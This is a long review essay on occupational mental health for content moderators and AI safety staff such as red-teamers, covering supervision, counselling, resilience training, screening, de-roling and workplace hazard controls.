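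Nobody can tell whether reflective supervision prevents harm, because none of the 28 papers reviewed by Huffhines and colleagues reports a randomised trial and only one used a control group. The controlled study found more insight among teachers who had reflective supervision, but it didn't show that they were less distressed. The quantitative studies averaged 55 participants. Huffhines and colleagues say they "fully embrace" reflective supervision, which lends some weight to their conclusion that its overall effectiveness is hard to establish.

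The evidence on clinical supervision is only a little better. Martin and colleagues reviewed 32 studies, including one randomised trial with 30 hospital staff. The trial found a large effect on burnout, but it was unclear how staff were assigned to groups, and the two groups were never compared statistically. Results varied across the six studies that compared burnout in supervised and unsupervised staff.

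The quality of supervision may matter more than whether staff receive it. In three of five studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed, staff with more effective supervision were less emotionally exhausted, and some health workers said that inadequate supervision had caused them stress. However, exhaustion may also lead staff to rate their supervisors lower.

Brooks and colleagues cover people who are closer to content moderators and analysts. Workers said in interviews that they valued supervision, but most quantitative studies found no significant link between a supervisor's support and STS. Danish child protection workers who had supervision about the personal impact of their work had *more* secondary trauma and exhaustion than those who didn't. Brooks and colleagues suggest that such supervision may increase distress, but it seems at least as likely that supervisors offered it to people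 who were already struggling. *Toward a resilient opioid treatment workforce* found less vicarious trauma and burnout among supervised counsellors, but it had few unsupervised counsellors to compare them with.

### Colleagues and counsellors

The first open survey of content moderators also included questions about coping. *Content moderator coping strategies* reports which strategies the moderators used and whether each was associated with less distress.

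| What moderators said | Share | Less distress? |
|---|---|---|
| They talk to colleagues about difficult material | 83% | Yes |
| They feel able to talk to a manager | Almost 90% | Yes |
| They do talk to a manager | 76% | No clear link |
| They talk to people outside work | 69% | No clear link |
| Their job offers a well-being service | Most | Yes |
| They use the well-being service | About two thirds | No clear link |

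Moderators who talked to colleagues also had less secondary trauma and greater well-being. Likewise, the 11 moderators of child sexual abuse material interviewed by Spence, Harrison and colleagues in *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* stressed the importance of colleagues' support. Friends and family may help less because moderators tell them less, either to protect them or because of a confidentiality agreement. The evidence for more formal peer schemes is weaker, since the naval trial of Trauma Risk Management found no significant benefit for mental health.

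At the single company that Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the well-being service, which provided counselling, had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress or well-being. About 61% of all the moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. Brooks and colleagues also cite a study of victim advocates, who support people affected by crime, in which counselling and support groups made no significant difference to STS.

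### Why counselling can look useless when it works

People tend to see a counsellor because they feel bad. Suppose half of a company's moderators score 14 on a distress questionnaire and the other half score 10. Everyone in the more distressed half sees a counsellor, which lowers their scores to 10. A survey taken afterwards will find no difference between those who used the service and those who didn't, even though counselling helped everyone who went.

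The same problem could make talking to colleagues look *more* useful than it is, because distressed moderators may withdraw from them. The table gives some reason to suspect that distress affects who seeks support. Feeling able to talk to a manager and having a well-being service were each associated with less distress, but talking to a manager and using the service weren't. Knowing that help is available can benefit everyone, even people who don't need it, whereas those who use it are more likely to be struggling. Alternatively, employers who provide counselling may be better employers in other ways.

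But the counselling may also have been poor. *Content moderator coping strategies* notes that some workplaces provide only generic or non-clinical services. In a study reviewed by Brooks and colleagues, police who investigated online child exploitation found appointments with psychologists unhelpful, partly because they thought the psychologists were uncomfortable hearing about the cases. Pendse and colleagues report that some moderators avoid counselling for fear of traumatising the counsellor, and that others would rather leave work at work. Cost can be an obstacle too. One contractor without adequate health insurance had to ask the company's full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist.

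Spence and DeMarco's survey does not help settle whether seeking support is useful. It measured "emotion-focused" coping, which includes turning to other people, but the paper links this coping to lower distress in one place and to higher distress a few lines later.

An employer could get a clearer answer by booking an optional counselling appointment for half its staff, chosen at random. It would then compare that entire half, including anyone who didn't go, with the other half. The two halves should start out about equally distressed, so a later difference would probably be due to the appointments.

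### Fear that the counsellor will tell the employer

In 2019, Facebook moderators employed by the contractor Accenture in Austin, Texas, had reason to worry about the confidentiality of their counselling. The Intercept (2019) reported on a letter alleging that managers had pressed several on-site counsellors to reveal what staff had discussed in trauma sessions. Moderators said that one counsellor refused and later resigned over it. According to Gizmodo, a manager told employees that Facebook had investigated and found no breach of trust, but that the company would remind its "wellness coaches" what they could and couldn't share.

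Such fears are fairly common. In the first survey, a fifth of moderators worried about the confidentiality of their well-being service. At the company in the later survey, 10% were concerned and another 21% were somewhat concerned. Moderators in the first survey who had these worries also tended to be more distressed, as Spence and DeMarco found. The fear could make people feel worse, but distressed people also have more to hide, and people who distrust the company in general may worry about its counsellors too.

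Surprisingly, moderators in the first survey who worried about confidentiality were about as likely as the others to use the service. Spence and DeMarco suggest that these moderators may attend but not engage in the same way. A moderator might discuss her sleep but not her drinking because she thinks her manager could find out. Attendance figures would then make the service look more effective than it is.

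### Resilience training

Resilience training aims to teach people to cope before they are in trouble. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, who were offered such a programme. In sessions held during paid time, participants used games, role play and discussion to practise skills such as calming the nervous system. Attendance was between 80% and 90%.

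All six authors worked for TaskUs, which employed the moderators and ran the programme. They say they had no part in delivering it and that nobody outside the research team saw individual answers.

Moderators' average STS score hardly changed. On a scale from 10 to 50, it was 21.1 after about two months in the job, 21.5 after about eight and 21.2 after about 14. (The surveys covered 18 months, but nobody in the final group had been in the job that long.) Savio and colleagues describe this stability as "underlining the protective effect of the intervention program".

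The study by Savio and colleagues had no control group, so it doesn't show that the programme kept moderators' scores stable. They might have been just as stable without it. TaskUs also uses a questionnaire to select its moderators, which may have kept out some vulnerable people. Moderators took the first survey after they had started work, so it would have missed any harm done in the first few weeks. Savio and colleagues say they can't draw firm conclusions about cause.

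Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed a third survey. The other 180 may have left the company, declined to answer, or joined too recently to be due another survey, and the paper's data don't show how many fall into each group. The published averages suggest that these 180 averaged about 22.3 for STS at the second survey, compared with 20.4 for those who went on to the third. That gap could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with struggling moderators being more likely to leave.

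Among the 131 who remained, STS rose by about one point, a change that was not statistically significant and is compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 2.6 points. Burnout rose by 1.2 points, and satisfaction from helping people fell by 1.6. Resilience, which the programme was supposed to build, fell by 0.9 points on a 40-point scale. These changes are small, and moderators might have declined more without the training, but the results provide little evidence that it worked.

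Savio and colleagues argue that a control group would have been unethical because it would have withheld a safety measure from people at risk. But that assumes the programme works, which is what a control group would have tested. They suggest comparing different programmes instead. A company could also introduce a new programme one team at a time, in random order, so that everybody gets it eventually.

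The randomised trial that Brooks and colleagues reviewed shows why this would be worth doing. It tested a 24-week programme for child welfare staff called the Resilience Alliance, which taught people to question self-defeating thoughts, regulate their emotions and draw on other people's support. The programme didn't reduce STS or burnout, or increase resilience. Another study followed Canadian public safety workers after a 13-week course in emotional resilience. The researchers found that an apparent decline in suicidal thoughts a year later came from people dropping out of the study.

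Training people for the job itself may be more promising. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey in which investigators who had been prepared for seeing child sexual abuse material had fewer symptoms. In a Brazilian study, emotional exhaustion stayed level among professionals who learned a method for treating sexually abused children, while it rose in a comparison group. Perhaps people find grim work less draining when they know how to do it well. But the evidence conflicts here too, since victim advocates who attended training and workshops had no less STS than others.

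### Support schemes for researchers

Universities have begun to combine several of these measures. In *Coping with Emotionally Challenging Research*, Skinner, Brance and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme that an institution could introduce in three stages. They developed it at the University of Bath after asking researchers in the humanities and social sciences what helped them and what else they wanted.

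- **Bronze** raises awareness and builds guidance on researchers' well-being into the ethics procedures that projects already go through.
- **Silver** adds training, clear routes to professional help, and a funded well-being plan for each researcher. A plan includes regular academic supervision, teamwork and extra time for looking after oneself.
- **Gold** extends this to the whole institution, so that its policies and everyday culture help to prevent distress as well as respond to it.

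Bennett and colleagues surveyed UK researchers and found that many wanted well-being plans but hardly any had them. Silver would provide these plans, but it requires funding that few of the researchers had ever requested.

Researchers' requests are a good starting point for designing a scheme, but they can't show whether the scheme reduces distress. The same limitation applies to *Best practices for supporting researchers' mental health in emotionally demanding research*, for which Quinton, Shepherd and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced researchers. They chose people who had published guidance on the subject or led groups devoted to it, so the interviewees probably already believed in such measures. They called for a research culture better informed by psychology and for clearer boundaries between researchers and their work.

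Bronze may do little on its own. In a study of home visitors reviewed by Huffhines and colleagues, a workplace policy on reflective supervision was not directly related to STS or burnout. But home visitors whose workplaces had a policy got good reflective supervision more consistently, which was associated with lower levels of both. A university that stops at Bronze may have good guidance that hardly anyone has time to follow. To evaluate the scheme, the university could introduce Silver in randomly chosen departments first and measure researchers' symptoms in all departments before and after.

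### What a screening score can tell an employer

Spence and DeMarco recommend screening staff for mental health problems, so that people get help without having to ask. How useful this would be depends on the questionnaire's sensitivity (the share of affected people who score above the cut-off) and specificity (the share of unaffected people who score below it).

Suppose an organisation screens 200 staff, of whom 10% have a condition that needs treatment. The questionnaire has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%.

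| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 16 | 27 | 43 |
| Below the cut-off | 4 | 153 | 157 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The questionnaire correctly flags 16 of the 20 affected people, but it also flags 27 who are unaffected, so only 37% of those above the cut-off are affected. The share is low because there are nine times as many unaffected people, and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If a quarter of the staff were affected, which is the top of the plausible range for people who see traumatic material on most working days, the figure would rise to about 64%.

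Whether 27 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the organisation uses the score. If it gives each of the 43 people a confidential conversation with a clinician, 27 lose an hour and 16 may get treatment they need. It would still need another way to reach the four ill people the score missed. If it instead uses the score to decide who may work on distressing projects, it will remove 27 healthy people from their work and leave those four in place.

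Screening applicants is harder still, because the employer wants to predict who *will* become ill, and most of those people have no symptoms yet. A questionnaire that detects current illness reasonably well could be much worse at predicting future illness. Brooks and colleagues state in their review's abstract that screening showed no benefit, but they found no study that directly tested pre-employment screening in these jobs. The closest was a study of Dutch police who support victims' families, in which neither selecting officers for the role nor giving them periodic "mental check-ups" was associated with STS. Brooks and colleagues also cite broader research suggesting that psychological tests add little to the selection of police officers.

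People may also stop answering honestly if their score could lose them a job. If half of the 16 affected people who would have scored above the cut-off hide their symptoms, the questionnaire will identify only eight of the 20 affected people and still produce the same 27 false alarms. An organisation that wants to find people who need help would therefore have to keep the scores from anyone who decides on hiring, promotion or assignments.

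## Which protective practices would transfer to AI safety work?

A practice that protects people in one job should carry over to another if it acts on a cause of harm that both jobs share. For example, muting a recording of an attack spares an analyst the sound, but this wouldn't help a red-teamer who works in text.

A practice has to work in the original job before it is worth borrowing, even if AI safety work causes distress in the same way. Debriefing has mostly failed to prevent PTSD, so upsetting experiences among red-teamers are no reason to debrief them.

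### Ten practices and three jobs

The table applies this test and rates the evidence behind each verdict. "Fair" means controlled trials in other groups, "weak" means surveys, interviews or short experiments, and "reasoning" means an argument without measurements. No verdict is based on a trial with AI safety staff.

| Practice | What it acts on | Red-teaming | Threat modelling | S-risk research |
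|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping needless viewing | Amount of distressing material | Yes; weak | Yes, for records of real attacks; weak | Little to drop; reasoning |
| Blurring and muting | Sights and sounds | Only for images and audio; weak | Only for images and recordings; weak | No; reasoning |
| Rotation and days free of the material | Frequency of exposure | Probably; weak | Partly; weak | Only as a rest; reasoning |
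| A firm end to the working day | Overwork and constant vigilance | Yes; weak | Yes; weak | Yes; weak |
| De-roling | Taking a character home | Worth trying; weak | Only for someone who plays the attacker; reasoning | No; reasoning |
| Compulsory debriefing | Reactions to a particular event | No; fair | No; fair | No; reasoning |
| Reflective supervision | Isolation and harsh self-judgement | Worth trying; weak | Worth trying; weak | Worth trying; reasoning |
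| Support from colleagues | Isolation | Yes; weak | Yes; weak | Yes, if they don't feed the fear; reasoning |
| Treatment for people who are ill | Established symptoms | Yes; fair | Yes; fair | Yes, for problems such as poor sleep; reasoning |
| A say in decisions, dissent channels and freedom to leave | Complicity and betrayal | Yes; weak | Yes; weak | Yes, if the employer is the problem; reasoning |

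Red-teaming is the AI safety work most like content moderation, so more of moderation's protective practices carry over to it. An s-risk researcher couldn't use several parts of a moderation company's programme.

### Imagined scenes, real dangers and moral objections

A threat modeller can't blur a scenario in his head, but he has some control over what he imagines. Woodhams and Duran suspect that picturing familiar places ties a stranger's trauma to one's own life, so he could set his invented attack in an invented town instead of at the station he uses every day. This takes little effort, though it might not work for someone who imagines the familiar station anyway. He could also work from diagrams and numbers wherever a vivid scene adds nothing to the analysis.

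Rotation fails for a different reason. A threat modeller who moves to the finance team for a month stops reading about attacks, but he still believes one is likely. He may sleep better because the hours are shorter. He could also feel worse, since some people who work on global risks said that doing something about the danger eased their dread. Spending two evenings a week with friends who never mention AI might help him more than a month in finance.

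If an engineer thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model, a counsellor can help her sleep and decide what to do, but how she feels won't determine whether the company releases it. If the company responds to her objection by offering counselling, she may reasonably conclude that it sees the objection as a psychological symptom.

She needs some influence over what the company does. It could send her team's findings directly to whoever decides on the release, and require that person to reply in writing. It could also let her take an objection to someone outside her management, and protect her from punishment for doing so. These internal channels matter more because, as Gillespie and colleagues note, red-teamers employed by a company may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaching its norms or a confidentiality agreement.

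This could protect her in two ways. Litz and colleagues count failing to prevent a wrong among the causes of moral injury, and someone who objected through a channel that could have changed the decision has less reason to think she stood by. Moral injury in Shay's sense comes from betrayal by leaders, and she is less likely to feel betrayed by leaders who answer objections honestly. The evidence is indirect, since it is only a correlation between leaders' support and feelings of betrayal among American drone personnel, and it doesn't cover dissent channels.

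A sham channel for raising concerns would probably do more harm than having none. An engineer who was never asked for her opinion can blame the company's indifference, but one who wrote a careful memo that nobody read was also misled about whether the company would listen. Even a company that considers her objections honestly will often decide against her. She then needs to be able to refuse the task or afford to leave.

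### How actors leave a role behind

De-roling is a routine for stepping out of a character at the end of a session. It suits red-teaming better than the other two jobs because red-teamers spend hours speaking as somebody else.

De-roling is more common in therapy than in theatre. *De-Roling from Experiences and Identities in Virtual Worlds* (Gualeni, Vella and Harrington, 2017) describes its use in dramatherapy, where patients act out scenes as part of their treatment. At the end, patients take off masks and costumes, leave the performance space, or talk about what they felt. The routine is supposed to give them some distance from the role and make the return to ordinary life less abrupt. Therapists repeat it each time, much like a ritual.

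K-State Today's *Student's research project looks at how de-roling may help actors* (2014) gives other examples, such as shaking out the limbs or handing a character's prop back to the director. Spotlight's *Parting with a Part* suggests choosing a threshold and leaving the character behind it. It warns actors against saving time by changing only partly or keeping on a full face of make-up, and says that some recommend showering straight after a show.

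Few actors learn any of this. In Byce's (2026) survey of 44 actors and educators, 23% felt equipped to "cool down" after a performance, and 40% (about 18 people) had experienced "emotional residue", meaning that a character's trauma or habits persisted in their own lives. The sample was small, and people with such experiences may have been more likely to respond.

### Does de-roling work?

Nobody really knows which practices would transfer, and it isn't clear how much harm there is to prevent. American Theatre's *Cooling Down* (2017) reports that psychologists who study acting are unsure whether or how acting affects actors' well-being, partly because so little research has been done in the United States. TheatreArtLife's pocket guide to de-roling (2024) says that no formal research-based guidelines exist and that its tips come from anecdote and clinical experience.

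The best-documented attempt is Kansas State University's 2013 student production of *columbinus*, a play based on the Columbine school shooting, with a cast close in age to the characters. Sally Bailey, who ran the university's drama therapy programme, taught the actors to de-role. The play's director believed that de-roling and the cast's support for one another helped them cope. A student researcher interviewed six of the eight actors and planned to compare them with actors who hadn't used de-roling. But the director's impression can't show how much de-roling helped apart from the cast's support, and the actors might have been fine without either.

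Simulated patients, who play ill people so that medical students can practise, may be a closer comparison with red-teamers. They repeat short, scripted roles for somebody else's benefit. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which actors playing patients with depression or advancing cancer began to have similar symptoms. But someone quoted in *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience* had played the same scene, about receiving bad news, about 28 times and didn't find it taxing, because it drew on nothing personal. Another compared leaving the role to taking off a coat and hanging it up.

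*Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment* reports no negative consequences from 294 simulations in which clinicians played people with mental disorders. The researchers avoided hiring professional actors because they thought actors would have difficulty leaving such roles. The clinicians were used to handling difficult emotions and could withdraw at any time, which may explain the result better than the safety of the task does.

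There is better evidence that imagining another person can change how people see themselves. *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir, 2022) reports six studies with the same basic design. Participants rated themselves, thought about another person in the same context, and rated themselves again. Their second ratings moved towards the other person's. When they rated memories of their own past, the shift was still there 48 hours later.

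If this happens to red-teamers, a ten-minute routine after work may not reverse it, because nothing in those studies shows that a ritual can. The studies also measured self-ratings, not distress. When the science writer Emma Young described earlier work on the effect, it was unclear whether the changes would meaningfully affect behaviour. This evidence gives a red-teamer who plays an abuser no reason to think she is becoming one.

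The research may be more useful for choosing personas. Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept*, found that people's views of themselves changed more when they imagined someone similar to them. That fits the simulated patient who drew on nothing personal. Red-teamers might therefore give their personas a different age, job and home town from their own, and build them from supplied notes instead of personal memories. But this could make them worse at the job. Pendse and colleagues quote a volunteer at the 2023 hackers' convention who got more interesting results by drawing on personal experience.

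### A routine for a red-teamer at home

Actors leave the theatre when they finish work, but red-teamers who work remotely may have no physical boundary between work and home. Pendse and colleagues suggest creating a digital boundary instead, by using a separate computer profile and separate chat applications for red-teaming.

Preparation could also help. In *Pre-roling*, Iuul, Dieckmann and Bruun (2026) developed a checklist for simulated patients from about 100 hours of observation at a training centre in Copenhagen. It covers the purpose of the scene, the character, what might be uncomfortable, and a signal for stopping. They noticed that simulated patients worried more about spoiling the illusion than about their own well-being. A red-teamer close to a successful attack could similarly put finishing it ahead of their own well-being.

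Her session might go like this:

1. She writes down what the test is for, describes the character in the third person, and sets a finishing time and a limit on what she will write.
2. She logs in to a profile with its own username and background, which she uses for nothing else.
3. When time is up, she saves the conversation and rates the harm before leaving the profile, so that the work won't pull her back later.
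4. She writes one sentence about what the character wanted and another about what she wanted, such as "He wanted instructions. I wanted to find out whether the model would refuse."
5. She moves the persona's notes to a shared folder and messages a colleague that she has finished, which stands in for handing back the prop.
6. She logs out, leaves the room, changes her jumper and talks to someone about anything else.

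Steps 3 to 6 take about ten minutes, and her employer should pay for them. The fourth step seems the most promising because it addresses shame directly by reminding her why she wrote those words. If she still feels ashamed the next day, she needs to talk to someone, and repeating the ritual more carefully is unlikely to help.

An employer could test the routine cheaply. Half of the sessions, chosen at random, would end with the routine and the other half with an ordinary ten-minute break. Red-teamers would report any intrusive thoughts and shame that evening and again two days later. The comparison should include the ordinary break because any benefit may come just from stopping work for ten minutes.

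### Talking about the work without giving away secrets

Pendse and colleagues point out that confidentiality agreements typically cover the vulnerabilities red-teamers find but may not cover how the work made them feel. That uncertainty does little to reassure someone who fears a lawsuit. An employer can remove it by stating in the agreement that staff may tell a clinician, a partner or a friend how the work affects them.

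Staff would then need to know roughly where the line is.

| | She or he can say | She or he leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer | "I've been playing somebody cruel, and his phrases come back at night." | The model, the prompts that worked and what it revealed |
| Threat modeller | "I keep picturing an attack in a place I use every day." | The target, the method and the gaps in its defences |
| S-risk researcher | "I can't stop thinking about the future I'm writing about." | Usually little, apart from details that would only frighten the listener |

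Staff can still reveal confidential information by talking about their feelings. If a red-teamer tells friends at another company that she hasn't slept since Tuesday's test, they may guess that the new model did something alarming. Leaving out dates and project names reduces that risk. Pendse and colleagues would like red-teamers from different companies to meet and compare how the work affects them, and members of such a group would need to leave out the same details.

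Some people will need to say more than this. Treatment for PTSD often involves going through a memory in detail, which is hard if the patient can say only that "something happened at work". So there is a good case for giving some clinicians permission to hear the details, including security clearance where the work is secret. A clinician who regularly works alongside the team would also understand the jargon and might be more comfortable with the material than the psychologists whom some police officers found unhelpful.

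Staff may see an embedded clinician as the employer's informant, as moderators in Austin had reason to fear. An outside organisation could employ her instead and keep her notes. It would tell staff in advance what she might have to disclose, such as an immediate danger to someone's life, and would never give managers statistics on groups so small that they could identify individuals. She would need supervision herself, since she'd be hearing about the same material all week. This arrangement is based on the reasons people give for not seeking help, but it would still need testing.

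Not everyone wants to see a clinician. Pendse and colleagues suggest private writing exercises for people who would rather not talk. They also suggest paying current and former red-teamers to act as ombudspeople, a role they take from newsrooms. These red-teamers would know how distress tends to look in their line of work and could direct people to support.

### Remove the hazard before supporting the person

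Safety engineers rank protective measures in order of preference. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), puts eliminating the hazard first, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls and, last, personal protective equipment. For example, a factory should stop using a toxic solvent, if it can, before resorting to masks.

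For a red team, elimination could mean dropping a second reading that nobody uses, and substitution could mean working from a transcript instead of a recording. NIOSH advises comparing the substitute's risks with the original's. One risk here is that a transcript or softened summary might hide a dangerous detail. A tool that hides severe text until the reader clicks is an engineering control. The University of Texas at Austin's *Hierarchy of Controls* classes rotation and rest breaks as administrative controls, and warns that these take significant and continuing effort from workers and supervisors. A rota that depends on a busy manager will probably lapse in the week before a release, when people need it most.

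Pendse and colleagues compare mental health support for red-teamers to firefighters' protective clothing, meaning that it is essential. But under the hierarchy of controls, employers rely on protective equipment only after doing everything else they can.

NIOSH also has a version for general well-being. *Hierarchy of Controls Applied to NIOSH Total Worker Health* (Lee, Hudson and colleagues, 2016) puts eliminating harmful working conditions first, followed by better policies, redesigned work, education and finally encouraging personal change. The CDC, NIOSH's parent public health agency, lists reporting unsafe practices without fear of reprisal as one example of the second level and better access to employer-sponsored benefits as one example of the third. In this hierarchy, dissent channels and health insurance come before resilience training.

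The international standard ISO 45003 can help an employer do this systematically. ISO (2021) describes it as guidelines for managing psychosocial risks, the risks to health that arise from how work is organised and how people treat one another at work. It fits into the wider safety system set out in ISO 45001 and applies to organisations of any size. BSI's *ISO 45003* calls it the first global standard of its kind and says it includes advice on recognising hazards. An AI company might list daily exposure, secrecy, sudden deadlines and the inability to refuse a task, then give each an owner and a review date. Following the standard would show that a company has a process for managing these risks, but not that the process works.

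Contractors easily fall outside any such system. Pendse and colleagues note that many red-teamers work project to project and get no mental health benefits from an employer. Gillespie and colleagues report that some outside experts are rewarded with credits for using the model, job opportunities or bragging rights. Contracts could include the same limits on exposure, paid time for supervision, and counselling that continues for six months after the project ends, since symptoms may outlast the work.

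Pendse and colleagues also propose an organisation like SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union. Its members can qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,540 or by working more than 106 days, not necessarily consecutive. Under a similar rule, a red-teamer with five 25-day contracts at five companies would qualify with 125 days, though no single company would have insured her. Someone who did only one 25-day project would still not qualify, so companies would have to insure people on short contracts themselves.

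### A team of eight over one month

Suppose a company has four red-teamers, one of them a contractor, three threat modellers and one s-risk researcher. The team's lead first finds out how many hours each person spends with severe material. She learns that two people read every severe conversation, although the second reading changes the rating only when the first reader was unsure. Limiting second readings to those cases cuts the time spent on them from 60 hours a month to 12.

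| | Severe material before | Severe material under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each red-teamer | 10 hours a week, over five days | 7 hours a week, on Tuesdays and Thursdays |
| Each threat modeller | 5 hours a week, over five days, a third of it recordings | 5 hours a week, over two days, mostly transcripts |
| S-risk researcher | None, but she often works until midnight | None, and she stops at six |
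| Whole team | 220 hours a month | 172 hours a month |

The red-teamers spend the rest of their time on tests that don't involve abuse or violence, and on tools and reports. The threat modellers estimate probabilities and check one another's assumptions.

In week one, everyone fills in a short questionnaire, which goes to an outside clinician, not the lead. Each person can rule out working on a topic without giving a reason, and one red-teamer rules out child abuse. Everyone, including the contractor, has an hour with an outside supervisor every two weeks.

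Nothing unusual happens in week two. The red-teamers spend ten minutes preparing for each session and ten minutes de-roling afterward. Every Friday, all eight answer five questions about sleep, intrusive thoughts, dread, workload and whether they can switch off.

On Monday of week three, the company brings a release forward, so two weeks of severe testing (56 hours) is now due by Friday. That would double each red-teamer's exposure that week from 7 hours to 14. The lead asks for more time and gets until the following Wednesday, so each person does 10 hours this week and 4 the next. If the company had refused, she would have told whoever decides on releases, in writing, that 16 hours of testing had not been done.

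The same week, a threat modeller opens a mislabelled file and finds a recording of a killing. The lead reviews how the file got there and tells him privately where he can get help. The clinician checks on him three or four weeks later.

The red-teamers finish the tests on Tuesday of week four. One of them has found a flaw that the company intends to fix only partly before the release. She objects to a reviewer outside her management, who replies in writing within five days and sides with the company. She asks to stop working on that model, and the lead agrees without cutting her pay, though she may still resign.

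Supervision, check-ins, preparation and de-roling take about 28 hours, or 2% of the team's 1,280 working hours. The cancelled readings have freed 48.

It is much harder to tell whether the plan improves anyone's health. On a team of eight, one person's bad month can hide any effect of the plan. If one person's score on the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale rises by 16 points and the other seven stay the same, the team's average rises by two. The lead also can't break the results down by job without learning how her only s-risk researcher is doing.

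She can still check whether the team is following the plan: how many hours each person spent on severe material, how many days they had without any, and whether objections were answered. She should also count the serious flaws the team finds, in case the protections are making the testing worse. The clinician can follow each person's answers over time. If exposure falls for three months and people sleep no better, the cause may be deadlines or fear of what AI will do, and cutting exposure further would be a mistake.

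Measuring the plan's effect on symptoms would take many teams. Suppose the plan lowers scores by five points on a scale with a standard deviation of ten. A trial would need about 63 people with the plan and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 16 teams of this size, and more if teammates tend to have similar scores. Several companies could run such a trial together by introducing the plan one team at a time, in random order.

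### Does this turn ordinary work into an illness?

Such a programme could medicalise ordinary work. Most people in comparable jobs aren't seriously distressed, and a weekly question about intrusive thoughts could teach a tired person to think of herself as traumatised. Greater attention to their own reactions may explain why the debriefed interviewers in Uganda reported more symptoms. This risk is a good reason to begin at the top of the safety order, because a company can cancel useless reading without treating anyone as a patient. The weekly questions are harder to defend, so they should be few and optional, and the company should drop them if nobody acts on the answers.

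A more serious objection is that these programmes make workers responsible for harm that their employer causes. People in the *AURA* workshops raised this concern. One worried that flexible support "leaves it up to" workers to make room for it when it should be part of the job. Another said they would probably skip even useful career events, because the time would come out of the hours on which the company measured productivity. De-roling is open to the same criticism, since an employer could recommend it in a leaflet, change nothing else, and, if workers still felt bad, blame them for not doing it properly.

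Pendse and colleagues accept that secure employment and collective bargaining might improve conditions, but argue that institutions change slowly and red-teamers also need help now. That seems right but incomplete. A red-teamer who finds that changing her jumper helps should be able to do it without waiting for a union. Her employer should also pay for the time, reduce her quota to match, and treat continuing distress in the team as a fault in the plan. In the month described above, a later release date did the most to protect the red-teamers in the bad week, and none of them could have arranged it alone.
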